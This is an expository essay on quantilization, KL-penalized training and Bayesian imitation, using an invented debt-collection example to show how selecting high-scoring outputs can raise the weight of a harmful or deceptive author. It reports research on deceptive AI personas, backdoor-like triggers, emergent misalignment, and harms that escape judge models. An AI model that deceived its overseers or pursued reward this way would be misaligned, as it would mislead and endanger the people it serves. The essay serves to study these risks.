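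*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that when three popular language models were asked for the title of one researcher's dissertation, all three got both the title and the year wrong.

### How small the divergence would have to be

Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance D in terms of the KL divergence: D ≤ √(KL/2), with KL in nats. A divergence of 0.0002 nats over a whole letter therefore allows a distance of up to 0.01. If the largest possible cost is 1, the distance bound at q = 0.01 is then 1.01, which guarantees nothing because the cost can never exceed 1.

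The bound from Pinsker's inequality is too pessimistic when the human rarely does harm. Its worst case is a shift between outcomes that are about equally common, such as a coin going from 50 to 51 percent heads. Raising the probability of an outcome from 0.01 percent to 1 percent is a shift of about the same size, but it takes a much larger divergence.

A sharper derivation keeps track only of harm. Draw a letter, then flip a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the letter's hidden cost, which lies between 0 and 1. The clerk's coin lands heads with probability 0.0001, and the model's with probability equal to its own expected cost. Replacing letters with coin flips discards information, so the divergence between the two coins can't exceed the divergence between the clerk and the model. Solving for the largest cost that each divergence allows gives:

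| KL divergence from careful clerk to model, whole letter | Model's largest possible expected cost | Bound at q = 0.1 | Bound at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 nats | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.045 |
| 0.002 nats | 0.0024 | 0.024 | 0.24 |
| 0.02 nats | 0.020 | 0.20 | 2.0 |

A small enough divergence from a careful clerk would therefore give a real guarantee. But even a divergence of 0.002 nats over an entire letter allows about as much harm as the three-author mixture does.

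Real models seem to be much further from people than this. The answers base models gave to Pew's economics questions were on average at least 0.25 from the respondents' answers in total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, that means an average divergence of at least 0.125 nats on a single multiple-choice answer, six times the largest figure in the table.

Designers also can't calculate the divergence from the training loss. If a model's loss on a letter is, say, 200 nats, nearly all of that may be the entropy of clerks' letters, and nobody knows that entropy to within a thousandth of a nat.

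All these calculations assume the model learned from careful clerks. The three-author mixture could have zero divergence from its own training documents and still cause 25 times as much harm as the clerk.

### Measuring the model's own cost

Designers could measure the model's expected harm directly, without comparing it to the clerk, because the theorem requires nothing else. Sampling works for a type of harm that occurs once in a few thousand letters and that readers can recognise. But very rare letters can account for most of the expected harm if they are severe enough. If one letter in a million did 1,000 times the damage of a forged court order, such letters would add 0.001 to the expected harm, counting a forged order as 1. That is ten times the careful clerk's total, and a sample of 30,000 letters would contain no such letter 97 percent of the time.

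*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if an event's probability is far below 1/n, its frequency in n samples is almost always zero, so sampling can't distinguish a probability of one in 10 billion from a far smaller one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates that direct sampling needs around a million outputs for an event with a probability of one in 100,000.

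Several groups have found methods that take less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling. The method adds a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more common, samples from this unsafe version, and corrects for the change. If a certain harmful answer is 100 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, each occurrence counts as a hundredth. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001, the careful clerk's rate.

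Small samples can also be misleading. In one experiment, researchers put 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose its most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

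An estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the next. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to trick the target, the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.0002 to 0.45. Each of the firm's prompts contains a different customer, debt and history, so the firm would need to sample its real prompts widely. The models tested were post-trained and sometimes refuse, so a base model's sensitivity to wording may be different.

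Importance sampling also works best for harms that designers already know to look for, because they have to build a version of the model that produces those harms. Liu and colleagues avoid building one by sampling only from the original model. They pause generation at intervals and group the unfinished outputs by the model's internal activations and later by a harm score. They then copy some outputs and drop others so that small groups get more continuations. Each copy gets a share of its group's probability, so the final estimate is unbiased even if the groups predict harm poorly.

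One study used a small model that writes children's stories to test the effect of broadening the definition of harm after sampling. A firm would be in this situation if it learned of a new kind of unlawful letter. Two methods that sample from a modified model, including Angell and colleagues', found only about 40 percent of the newly defined harm. Three of the four reported versions of the study's own method came within 3 percent of the reference value.

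The estimates are still noisy. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the reference rate of harm was 0.0025, the same as the mixture's. With 1,024 samples each, Liu and colleagues' method averaged 0.0031 over five runs, Angell and colleagues' averaged 0.0057, and a third method found no harm. On a story prompt with a rate of about one in 80,000, the best version of Liu and colleagues' method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and its estimates varied between runs by more than the rate itself.

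Quantilization needs an upper limit on the harm the base would do, so underestimating that harm is more dangerous than overestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimators on small transformers with one, two and four layers, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method tended to overestimate, which the paper suggests may be preferable in audits of catastrophic risk. The events were single predicted words, which are far simpler than a letter that deceives a debtor.

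Another option is to forecast rare harms from a smaller set of prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest probabilities of harm in a set of prompts grow predictably as the set gets larger. The tests covered two Claude models and their base models. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones. Underestimating the base's cost by a factor of ten loosens the guarantee as much as lowering q from 1 to 0.1.

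All these methods, like reading letters by hand, find only the harm that a judge can recognise. Angell and colleagues note that their judge models make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that a judge doesn't detect.

Carey tested quantilizers that had learned their base from recorded human play in simulations, where the experimenter can know the hidden cost exactly. In all three tasks, they beat agents that maximized the proxy score. But in a pinball game where hidden effects were never beneficial, so the theorem applied, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Carey points out that these quantilizers had only samples from the base and only approximated the selection step, and that either error may undermine the guarantee.

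## What happens to the predicted author when outputs are selected for high scores?

A quantilizer cannot make any letter more than 1/q times as likely, so no author's share of the letters can grow by more than that factor either. Selection can still change the mixture of authors drastically within that limit, because it favours whichever author most often writes high-scoring letters. If the score measures quick payment, that may well be the ruthless collector from the story.

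Write w(h) for the weight the model gives to author h after reading the prompt, and s(h) for the share of that author's letters that score above the cut-off. By Bayes' rule, the author's weight among the letters the quantilizer keeps is

w(h) · s(h) / Σ w(h) · s(h).

The sum runs over all the authors. It equals q, the share of the model's letters that pass.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that threats bring in money quickly. Half of the collector's letters then score above the cut-off, compared with 1 in 200 of the careful clerk's and 1 in 1,000 of the careless clerk's.

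| Source of the letter | Weight before selection | Share of its letters that pass | Weight after selection | Its part of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.485 | 0.00005 |
| Careless clerk | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
| Story about a ruthless collector | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.102 |

About 1 percent of the letters pass, and the collector in the story wrote half of them. A letter from the collector is 100 times as likely to pass as one from the careful clerk, so selection raises the odds that the collector rather than the clerk wrote a letter from 1:95 to roughly even. The expected harm rises from 0.0025 to about 0.10, or one seriously harmful letter in ten.

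The bound at this value of q is about 0.25. The expected harm is lower because the calculation assumes each author's harmful letters score no better than that author's other letters. If the harmful letters were each author's highest-scoring ones, which seems plausible for the collector, the expected harm would be about 0.22.

Nineteen in twenty unfiltered letters read like a careful clerk's work, but only about half of the filtered ones do. A firm that checks the model only before adding the filter will therefore overestimate how many of its letters read that way, so it has to test the filtered output.

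Selection can also make the mixture safer. Suppose the score rewards letters that correctly state the debt, the due date and the customer's rights. If 2 percent of the careful clerk's letters pass, 0.5 percent of the careless clerk's and 0.1 percent of the story's, the expected harm falls to about 0.0003, an eighth of the unfiltered model's. But such a score already measures much of what the designers care about, and they wanted quantilization for cases where they have no such score.

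### Reinforcement learning as the same inference

Developers usually apply a score by training the model on it instead of discarding low-scoring samples. In a common recipe, they use reinforcement learning to raise the model's average reward r, and subtract a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the pretrained model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work out the distribution that does best on this objective. If P₀ is the pretrained model, it is

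P*(x) = P₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, put the reward inside the logarithm of the KL divergence. For any model P, the objective then equals β log Z − β KL(P‖P*), which is largest when P = P*.

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence for each text. In filtering, the evidence is 1 for text that passes and 0 for text that fails, so a quantilizer's output is what the base predicts given that the text scored above the cut-off. Korbak and colleagues treat filtering and penalized training as two ways to approximate the same kind of posterior.

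The training route also changes the author in the three-author mixture. If high-scoring letters get a reward of 1, all others get 0, and β is 0.2, the probability of each high-scoring letter rises by a factor of e⁵, about 148, relative to the others. At the optimum, the story's weight is about 31 percent and the expected harm is about 0.06.

Because these rewards lie between 0 and 1, no letter can become more than 148 times as likely, so the optimal policy has a cap much like a quantilizer's. An unbounded reward provides no such cap, which is why Hubinger and colleagues recommend a bounded one. Korbak and colleagues show that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, as a maximizer does.

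Real training may not reach this optimum. Korbak and colleagues point out that in experiments, average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, which their Bayesian account does not yet explain. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible but uncertain that a model trained on human feedback still predicts text under some condition. One sign against this is that such models often settle on a narrow range of outputs, which the theoretical optimum would not do. They worry that training might instead turn the machinery the model used to predict people into an agent that pursues reward. There would then be no predicted author whose caution could limit the harm.

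Even if training does act as conditioning, designers may not know what condition they have imposed. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a reward for helpfulness, which fits a document written by a very helpful AI but also one written by an AI that pretends to be helpful.

### Asking for more ability

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing a generative model makes it both more powerful and more dangerous. It starts with a single sample from a model that imitates a good person. This is about as safe as a random good person, and about as unlikely to solve a problem in quantum chemistry.

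The designer can then ask for a "good and extremely capable person". This gives access to the best human performance but raises the odds of a bad outcome. For example, the model might play a biologist who invents a very beneficial technology that also makes engineered pandemics easier. The post points out that more capable humans would bring the same danger without any AI.

If we draw many samples and keep the best, it may come from a biologist more capable than anyone likely to be alive, a real expert on the best day of their life, or a deceptive AI posing as a capable, good biologist. As q falls, the selected authors become more powerful and less like the people whose conduct justified trusting the base. According to the post, there is no clear way to exclude the non-human ones.

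Selection is also an inefficient way to gain ability. Keeping the best of 1,000 samples adds about ten bits of selection, and adding another ten bits would take about a million samples in total. The post concludes that quantilizing probably cannot compete with using a bigger model and training it for longer.

According to one reply, the post makes the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't use a generative model at all. The numbers give this limited support. A maximizer that searches over every possible letter is certain to send the forged court order, while the filtered mixture does serious harm in one letter out of ten. But the reply's claim covers only cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, and the three-author mixture is not safe.

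Another reply notes that the guarantee disappears if hidden cost has no upper limit, and the post's author doubts that useful limits exist. In the invoice example, the limit of 1 is reasonable because one letter can do only limited damage, but a biologist's plan has no comparable limit.

The replies also suggest ways to reduce the computation. A developer could train a second model on the filtered outputs, so that the selection happens once. A more elaborate proposal, online generative modelling, repeats this step. The model learns from examples labelled with their rewards, and the designer asks for a reward in, say, the top 5 percent of those seen so far. The outputs go back into the training data, so the designer keeps asking for a fairly good biologist while the standard for "fairly good" rises with each round. The commenter who proposed this did not know whether it would be safer.

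The invoice example suggests that repeating the selection increases the expected harm. Suppose the firm trains a new model on the letters that passed, and this model reproduces the three authors at their new weights, each writing as before. About a quarter of its letters now score above the old cut-off, and 99 percent of those came from the story. The expected harm reaches 0.2, the collector's own rate, after two rounds.

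The post's author agreed that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden jump to predicting an AI, and he thought this approach was better than asking for a superhuman model directly. But he found it quite plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a very dangerous misaligned model.

### When an AI is the likeliest author

In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly the work of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly the work of a computer. Hubinger and colleagues argue from this comparison that as AI systems improve, asking for excellent output increasingly amounts to asking for AI output. A model that has learned this will continue an excellent text as an AI would.

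Most AI authors would be harmless. For a letter about an overdue invoice, the most likely AI author is an ordinary commercial assistant, whose letters may well do less harm than the ruthless collector's. Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with much harder requests, such as a full solution to the problem of aligning AI within a year. People are very unlikely to produce one that fast, whereas a powerful misaligned AI that wanted to manipulate its readers could easily publish something that looked like one. Both explanations are improbable, but a good predictor may give the second a higher probability.

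The model can predict a malign superintelligence as the author even if its training data contains no text by one. It only has to give some probability to such an AI existing, and impressive text raises that probability. Even a model that isn't superhuman can be dangerous in this way. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do, and whose advice nobody should trust.

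*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a forum post on how to use such predictors for research, puts this in terms of odds. Suppose the prompt describes an event that has probability x in a world without a manipulative AI. The post assumes that a manipulative AI would know what the designers were going to ask for and could always make it happen, so the event has probability 1 in a world with one. Seeing the event then multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by 1/x. If the model initially gave a manipulative AI a probability of 1 percent and x is one in 100, that probability rises to about a half, by the same arithmetic that raised the story's weight.

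The post argues from this that designers should never ask for an event whose probability is below the model's prior odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that their best alternative plan succeeds. With prior odds of 1 to 99 and an alternative with a 10 percent chance of success (odds of 1 to 9), the limit is about one in 900. If they ask for anything less likely, the risk of manipulation from that one request exceeds the alternative plan's risk of failure. The post describes this as an extreme limit that a sensible plan would stay well above.

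A commenter on the post questions the assumption that the AI can always meet the request. If designers choose at random among ten equally good requests, the AI can guess the right one only a tenth of the time, so the evidence for manipulation should be ten times weaker. The reply gives an example with four mutually exclusive events, each with probability 1/8. Requesting one at random and getting it doubles the odds of manipulation, but so does requesting any one of the four, which has probability 1/2. Randomizing gains nothing here over a less specific request. The commenter accepts this, but the person who replied wants a more rigorous proof before abandoning the idea, since randomizing might still help in more complicated cases.

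Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar floor. Under the same assumption, they expect the model to predict output from a malign superintelligence once a request is less likely than the model's baseline probability that one already exists. They think this baseline could be quite high by the time such powerful predictors exist. The floor is set by the model's own estimate, which the designers may not know.

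A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of outputs can raise an author's weight from w to at most w/q. If the model gives a malign AI a one-in-a-million chance of being the author, keeping the best of 1,000 samples raises that to at most one in 1,000. If q is as small as w, the malign AI could write every selected output. Mild selection is therefore fairly safe if w is tiny, but a prompt that asks for extraordinary work may raise w before any selection.

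As a remedy, Hubinger and colleagues propose asking the model for less. Designers could list requests in order of decreasing probability, measure the quality of the output at each step, and stop when it no longer improves. Asking for more than the model can do adds danger without adding ability. They cap requests at what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, such as five years. A request for something no human society could do practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI author.

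Hubinger and colleagues also see some promise in decision transformers, models that predict the reward before writing the output that earns it. Designers can request an exact level of reward, which the group likens to quantilization. But a careless user can easily request a reward far above any the model saw in training.

### Tasks that the base can barely do

Some tasks need little selection. Suppose people steer a robot by joystick to make coffee and succeed half the time. If a model imitates them well, the top quarter of its attempts are all successes. A 0.25-quantilizer, which samples from that quarter, makes coffee reliably with only two bits of selection, and the successes need not come from an unusual author.

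Sudoku is much harder for an imitator that can't reason as a person does. If one attempt in a million is correct, the top 1 percent of a million draws consists of one correct grid and 9,999 wrong ones, so a 0.01-quantilizer solves the puzzle once in 10,000 attempts.

Training with a KL penalty can get past this obstacle. With a reward of 1 for a correct grid and β set to 0.05, Korbak and colleagues' formula gives an agent that answers correctly 99.8 percent of the time, because the correct grid becomes about a million times as likely as it was under the base. The same training can raise the probability of a harmful action that scores equally well by the same factor. Intermediate penalties limit this increase more tightly but make correct answers less likely, and none of them makes the agent solve the puzzle as a human would.

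The difficulty is greater for tasks that nobody has accomplished, such as curing cancer or supervising the training of a superhuman AI. A base that imitates people gives a successful plan a tiny probability, perhaps one in a trillion. To get such a plan, designers have to accept unlikely actions and set q near one in a trillion. Any author the model gives more than a trillionth of its weight could then supply the answer.

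Selecting in small steps can hide how much selection has occurred. Suppose the firm builds a letter one paragraph at a time and keeps only paragraphs that score well, and that the collector's paragraphs pass twice as often as the careful clerk's. After ten paragraphs, the odds that the collector is the author have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so odds of 1 to 95 have become about 11 to 1, although no single choice was strict. Selecting step by step also leads into situations that the people behind the base never faced, where their record is no evidence of what a careful person would do.

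### Experiments on apparent authorship

No one seems to have tested the central prediction directly by drawing many outputs from a base model, keeping the highest-scoring ones and checking who appears to have written them. Several 2026 studies cover parts of the question.

Prompting for a particular author has limited effect on style. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B wrote 1,000 posts in the styles of 50 bloggers. The prompts ranged from a bare summary of the content to samples of the blogger's writing alongside contrasting samples from others. On a measure of similarity between authors, a blogger's own posts scored 0.756 and a different blogger's posts scored 0.626. The model's posts scored below 0.626 with every kind of prompt, so by this measure they were less like the blogger's writing than another person's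 posts were.

Stronger models also fall short of matching individual authors. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) measured the distance between real reviews and imitations of them by models including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's imitations were the closest, but they were still further from the real reviews than two genuine reviews by the same person were from each other. The type of prompt usually made little difference.

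A designer who prompts a model to write as a world-class biologist may get only the model's rough impression of one. *R²A* (2026), a proposal for training models to adopt personas, separates two possible causes. The model may select the wrong persona for the task, or select the right one and play it badly. Selecting for high scores can correct for either cause, because the score depends on the output regardless of the prompt, but it will also favor an impostor who imitates a biologist convincingly.

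Personas influence decisions more than these results on style might suggest. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models act as characters in simulated stories. In about a quarter of their decisions, the written persona and the model's own tendency favored different actions. In those cases, five of the models followed the persona 54 to 68 percent of the time, and Gemini followed it 36 percent of the time. One character's persona led a model to investigate and confront people where the same model without it waited or approached cautiously. Models without a written persona at first inferred the character from the story so far, but drifted away from it as the transcript grew. This fits the idea that a model infers its author from context, though the inference was unstable.

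Chess-style reasoning also requires that a model can tell AI text from human text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model claimed its own writing with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 and text by people with a probability near zero. When the researchers assigned it different personas, each persona recognised its own text best. A model with this ability could treat polished, AI-like prose as evidence of an AI author. But the researchers asked about authorship directly, and a model may not use the same knowledge when it continues a document.

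The closest evidence to selection comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen texts. According to Marks and colleagues, fine-tuning shifts a model towards the persona that best explains the texts. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters, which contained no direct evidence about the AI assistant. The assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled. In one set of stories, for example, helpful and friendly characters talked about crows when a trigger appeared. The paper describes the transfer as pattern matching over the model's internal states, which is looser than the exact Bayesian updating in the calculations above.

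*Story Imprinting* also cites 2025 research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The research traced this effect to features of malicious personas that already existed in the base model. Training that selected for one kind of output strengthened a character who would produce it, along with that character's other habits.

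## Why does a Bayesian imitator give probability to actions no demonstrator has taken?

The ruthless collector could write letters because the training documents included fiction. Suppose the designers instead train a model only on letters that trusted clerks wrote while recovering real debts. The model is then an imitator that predicts what the clerks, its demonstrators, will do next. Even if it learns from these letters as well as probability theory allows, it will give some probability to letters that none of the clerks would ever send.

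### A weighted mixture of hypotheses

The ideal learner is a Bayesian imitator. It starts with a set of hypotheses about the demonstrators, each of which gives a probability to every possible next action in light of everything so far. Each hypothesis ν has a prior weight w(ν), and the weights add up to one. After a record x of past actions, its posterior weight is

w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

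where ν(x) is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the whole record. The imitator predicts the next action a by averaging the hypotheses at their current weights:

ξ(a | x) = Σ w(ν | x) · ν(a | x).

Suppose the imitator gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses, one that clerks threaten legal action in 2 percent of letters and the other that they do so in 10 percent. It first predicts a threat with probability 6 percent. It then sees 50 letters, one of which contains a threat. That record is about 13 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so the first hypothesis's weight rises to 93 percent, and the imitator's prediction falls to 2.6 percent.

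This is the same formula that weighted the possible writers of a document. Here it takes as given that the writers are trusted clerks, and the only uncertainty is about what trusted clerks do.

### After n letters without a forgery

In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen on every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also works for clerks. Let the hypotheses be all the possible rates p, from 0 to 1, at which clerks forge court orders, and give them equal prior weight. After n letters with no forgery, the posterior weight of a rate p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of p under those weights is

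[1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2).

After 9,998 honest letters, the imitator gives a forged order a probability of exactly one in 10,000. This happens to match the careful clerk's rate in the earlier examples, but the imitator would give the same probability for clerks who would never forge anything.

A better prior greatly lowers the probability of a forgery. Suppose the imitator puts half its prior weight on the hypothesis that clerks never forge, and spreads the other half evenly over all forgery rates from 0 to 1. After n honest letters, the second half has a weight of 1/(n + 2), and the average forgery rate within it is also 1/(n + 2). The probability that the next letter is a forgery is the product of the two, 1/(n + 2)², or one in 100 million after 9,998 letters.

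The probability of forged orders reaches zero only if the imitator's prior ruled out forgery. Statisticians advise against such priors, because no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. Dennis Lindley named this advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Designers could still set the probability of forged orders to zero by hand, but they can do this only for harms they have thought of.

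Small probabilities for individual actions also add up. If the imitator recognises 1,000 kinds of letter and treats them alike at first, Laplace's rule gives a kind seen s times in n letters a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 1,000). Suppose the clerks only ever use 100 of those kinds. After 9,000 letters, the 900 unused kinds still have a combined probability of 9 percent.

### Two clerks with the same past

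With more letters from the same office, all these figures shrink. A change in circumstances is a harder problem. Consider two hypotheses about the clerks:

- The first clerk always follows procedure.
- The second clerk follows procedure until the office changes its software, and from then on forges a court order for every customer.

If the software has never changed, both hypotheses gave every letter in the file the same probability. Bayes' rule then multiplies their weights by the same factor for each letter, so the odds between them stay equal to the prior odds, however many letters the file holds.

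The imitator should give the first clerk more weight, because the second is more complicated. A common prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the clause about the software takes 20 bits, the second clerk has 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the first clerk's weight. On the day the software changes, the imitator therefore gives a forged order a probability of about one in a million.

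| Honest letters seen | Rule of succession | Half the prior weight on "never" | Second clerk, on the day the software changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 9,998 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| 999,998 | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |

A single ordinary letter from a real clerk after the change would rule out the second clerk. It would not rule out a clerk who turns to forgery when the firm moves to a new building, or when the court renames its forms. Cohen and colleagues call such a situation an unprecedented event, meaning one of a describable kind that has not yet occurred in the history the imitator has seen. They point out that developers of self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions constantly, despite having enormous datasets.

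The argument covers any set of demonstrators. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event E and follows a different policy afterwards. If the twin needs Δ more bits to describe, its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's, and the ratio of their weights does not change until E happens. This holds whichever hypothesis the data favour.

More data helps indirectly, by covering more varied situations. If an imitator has seen hundreds of offices change their software without any outbreak of forgery, it can dismiss the simple version of the second clerk, who starts forging when the software changes. The only versions left have a more specific trigger, such as a change to one particular program in one particular month. If describing such a version takes 40 bits instead of 20, its weight is about one in a trillion. More data from a single office where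 nothing changes would not reduce that weight.

### Solomonoff induction

The length of a hypothesis in bits depends on the language used to describe it. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, uses a programming language that can express any computation. Its hypotheses are all the predictors a computer program can specify, and a program of length L bits has prior weight 2⁻ᴸ. Cohen and colleagues use a language in which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to one. In a toy language with only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, the weights would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A computer that read its program from fair coin flips would run each program with these probabilities.

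This prior gives some weight to every computable way the clerks might behave, and strange behaviours keep more weight when they take fewer bits to specify. "After the change, send no more letters" takes only a few bits beyond the trigger. "After the change, send this particular 300-word letter" might take 2,000 because the program has to contain the letter, so its weight is too small to matter.

Some harmful actions are simple. If the file includes letters that enclose genuine court orders, a short program can forge one by copying the last order and changing the name. "Do whatever scores highest" is also a short program if the score is easy to write down. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an open-minded imitator should be especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour in new situations, and their main theorem, about agents that optimize under a KL budget, depends on this.

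The imitator is nevertheless excellent by the standard that training uses. The mixture gives any record at least w(μ) times the probability that the true hypothesis μ gives it, because μ is one of the terms in the sum. The total KL divergence from the clerks to the imitator, over any number of letters, is therefore at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits. If a 1,000-bit program describes the clerks, this bound is 1,000 bits, or an average of 0.001 bits per letter over a million letters. Keeping the second clerk in the mixture adds about 0.0000014 bits, once, on the first letter after the software changes, so dropping him would barely improve the imitator's predictions.

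No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, though programs can approximate it ever more closely. Cohen and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic as a machine learning algorithm. They treat it as a formal model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, and argue that a fault in this ideal is a reason for designers to be wary of learners that come closer to it. They also cite a suggestion by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs.

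### New letters that the clerks really would write

Some of the probability that an imitator gives to new letters is justified. Careful clerks sometimes do things for the first time, such as writing to the executor of a dead customer's estate. An imitator that excluded everything absent from the file would be wrong whenever they did. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of everything that a source can produce but that doesn't appear in a sample.

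*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem during the Second World War, as part of the effort to break the German Enigma ciphers. The Good–Turing method estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next item will be of a kind not in the sample, as the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If 150 letters in a file of 10,000 are the only ones of their kind, about 1.5 percent of future letters should be of kinds not on file. This is because, if we take each letter out in turn and check whether the rest of the file contains another like it, the check fails for exactly those 150.

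For a sample of n items, the estimate of the missing mass is too high by at most 1/n on average. That can still be a large error relative to a tiny missing mass, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator has a small relative error for every possible source. If no letter in the file is unique, the estimate is zero, even though there may be rare kinds that the clerks haven't used yet.

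Kalai and Vempala built their lower bound on false statements from this estimate. A model is calibrated, roughly, if the statements to which it gives a certain probability have that probability on average in the text it learned from. Such a model has to give unseen facts, as a group, about as much probability as they really have. But it cannot tell an unseen fact from a falsehood of the same form. For every person's true birthday there are 364 false ones, so nearly all of the probability it sets aside for unseen birthdays goes to wrong dates. The result is

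rate of false statements ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − a small correction.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that a calibrated learner need not do much worse than this bound. A model that gives up calibration can avoid such errors altogether, for example by answering "I don't know" to every question outside a fixed list.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, trace a calibrated model's unavoidable false statements to a simpler property than calibration. They call this property innovation, the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that innovates will, with high probability, give some weight to falsehoods, and more training data alone cannot prevent this. A model that never innovates only repeats its training data, so such an imitator would send new customers copies of other people's letters. Kalai,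 Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add that pretraining creates the pressure towards false statements, and that tests scoring only accuracy then continue to reward unwarranted guesses.

The Bayesian imitator similarly has to reserve some probability for letters that clerks have yet to write. It can't be sure which letters those are, so some of that probability goes to letters clerks would never write.

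But the theorems don't establish how often an imitator would forge court orders. They assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for how people behave. An imitator trained on thousands of honest letters can learn that clerks are honest, and will then assign far more probability to a letter to an executor than to a forged order. Kalai and Vempala likewise see no statistical reason for a model to make errors about facts that follow a rule. Their framework also counts as false anything the source would never produce, and most letters that no clerk would send are merely odd.

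The theorems don't cover the change of software. Kalai and Vempala assume a fixed world and documents drawn independently from it, so the missing mass measures how often something new turns up under familiar conditions. The number of unique letters in the file can't be used to predict what clerks will do under new conditions.

### Variety among clerks and ignorance about them

A Bayesian imitator may give a 2 percent probability to a legal threat in the next letter for either of two reasons. It may put all its probability on the hypothesis that clerks threaten legal action in 2 percent of such cases, so that the figure reflects variation in what clerks do. Or it may put 98 percent on the hypothesis that they never do so in this situation and 2 percent on the hypothesis that they always do, so that the figure reflects the imitator's ignorance of what clerks do.

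In the first case, the probability of a threat stays at about 2 percent however many letters arrive from real clerks. In the second, one letter from a real clerk in that situation settles whether clerks threaten. The cases also differ if the imitator writes to 50 customers and treats each of its own letters as evidence about the clerks. In the first case, it will threaten about one of the 50. In the second, it will most likely threaten none, but if it threatens the first customer, it will threaten all the others too.

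Designers who quantilize over the imitator want only the spread that comes from variation in the letters clerks have sent, because the firm has some record of what happened after those letters. It has no such record for a letter that got its probability from the imitator's uncertainty about what clerks would send.

If the clerks really had a one in a million chance of turning to forgery, an imitator that forged with that probability would be exactly as dangerous as they are. So, averaged over the imitator's own probabilities, its uncertainty about the clerks adds no danger. But the designers chose these clerks because they trusted them, and they may know things about the clerks' honesty that the file of letters doesn't show, which would make the extra one in a million chance of forgery an error by their estimate.

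Whether the error matters depends on the strength of selection. As with the malign AI author, mild selection leaves the second clerk rare, but if q is one in a million, he could write every letter the quantilizer keeps. One remedy is to give each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns it. This removes most of the probability that comes from disagreement between hypotheses and keeps the variety they agree on.

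### Would a perfect predictor leave anything to choose from?

In an online discussion of quantilization, a commenter drew a dilemma from the same distinction. A near-perfect predictor would leave a quantilizer only one option, as with the clerk who is certain to send a particular letter. A less accurate predictor would offer others, but they would reflect the learning algorithm more than the person. The commenter suggested that people could deliberately act at random, but did not see how they would do it.

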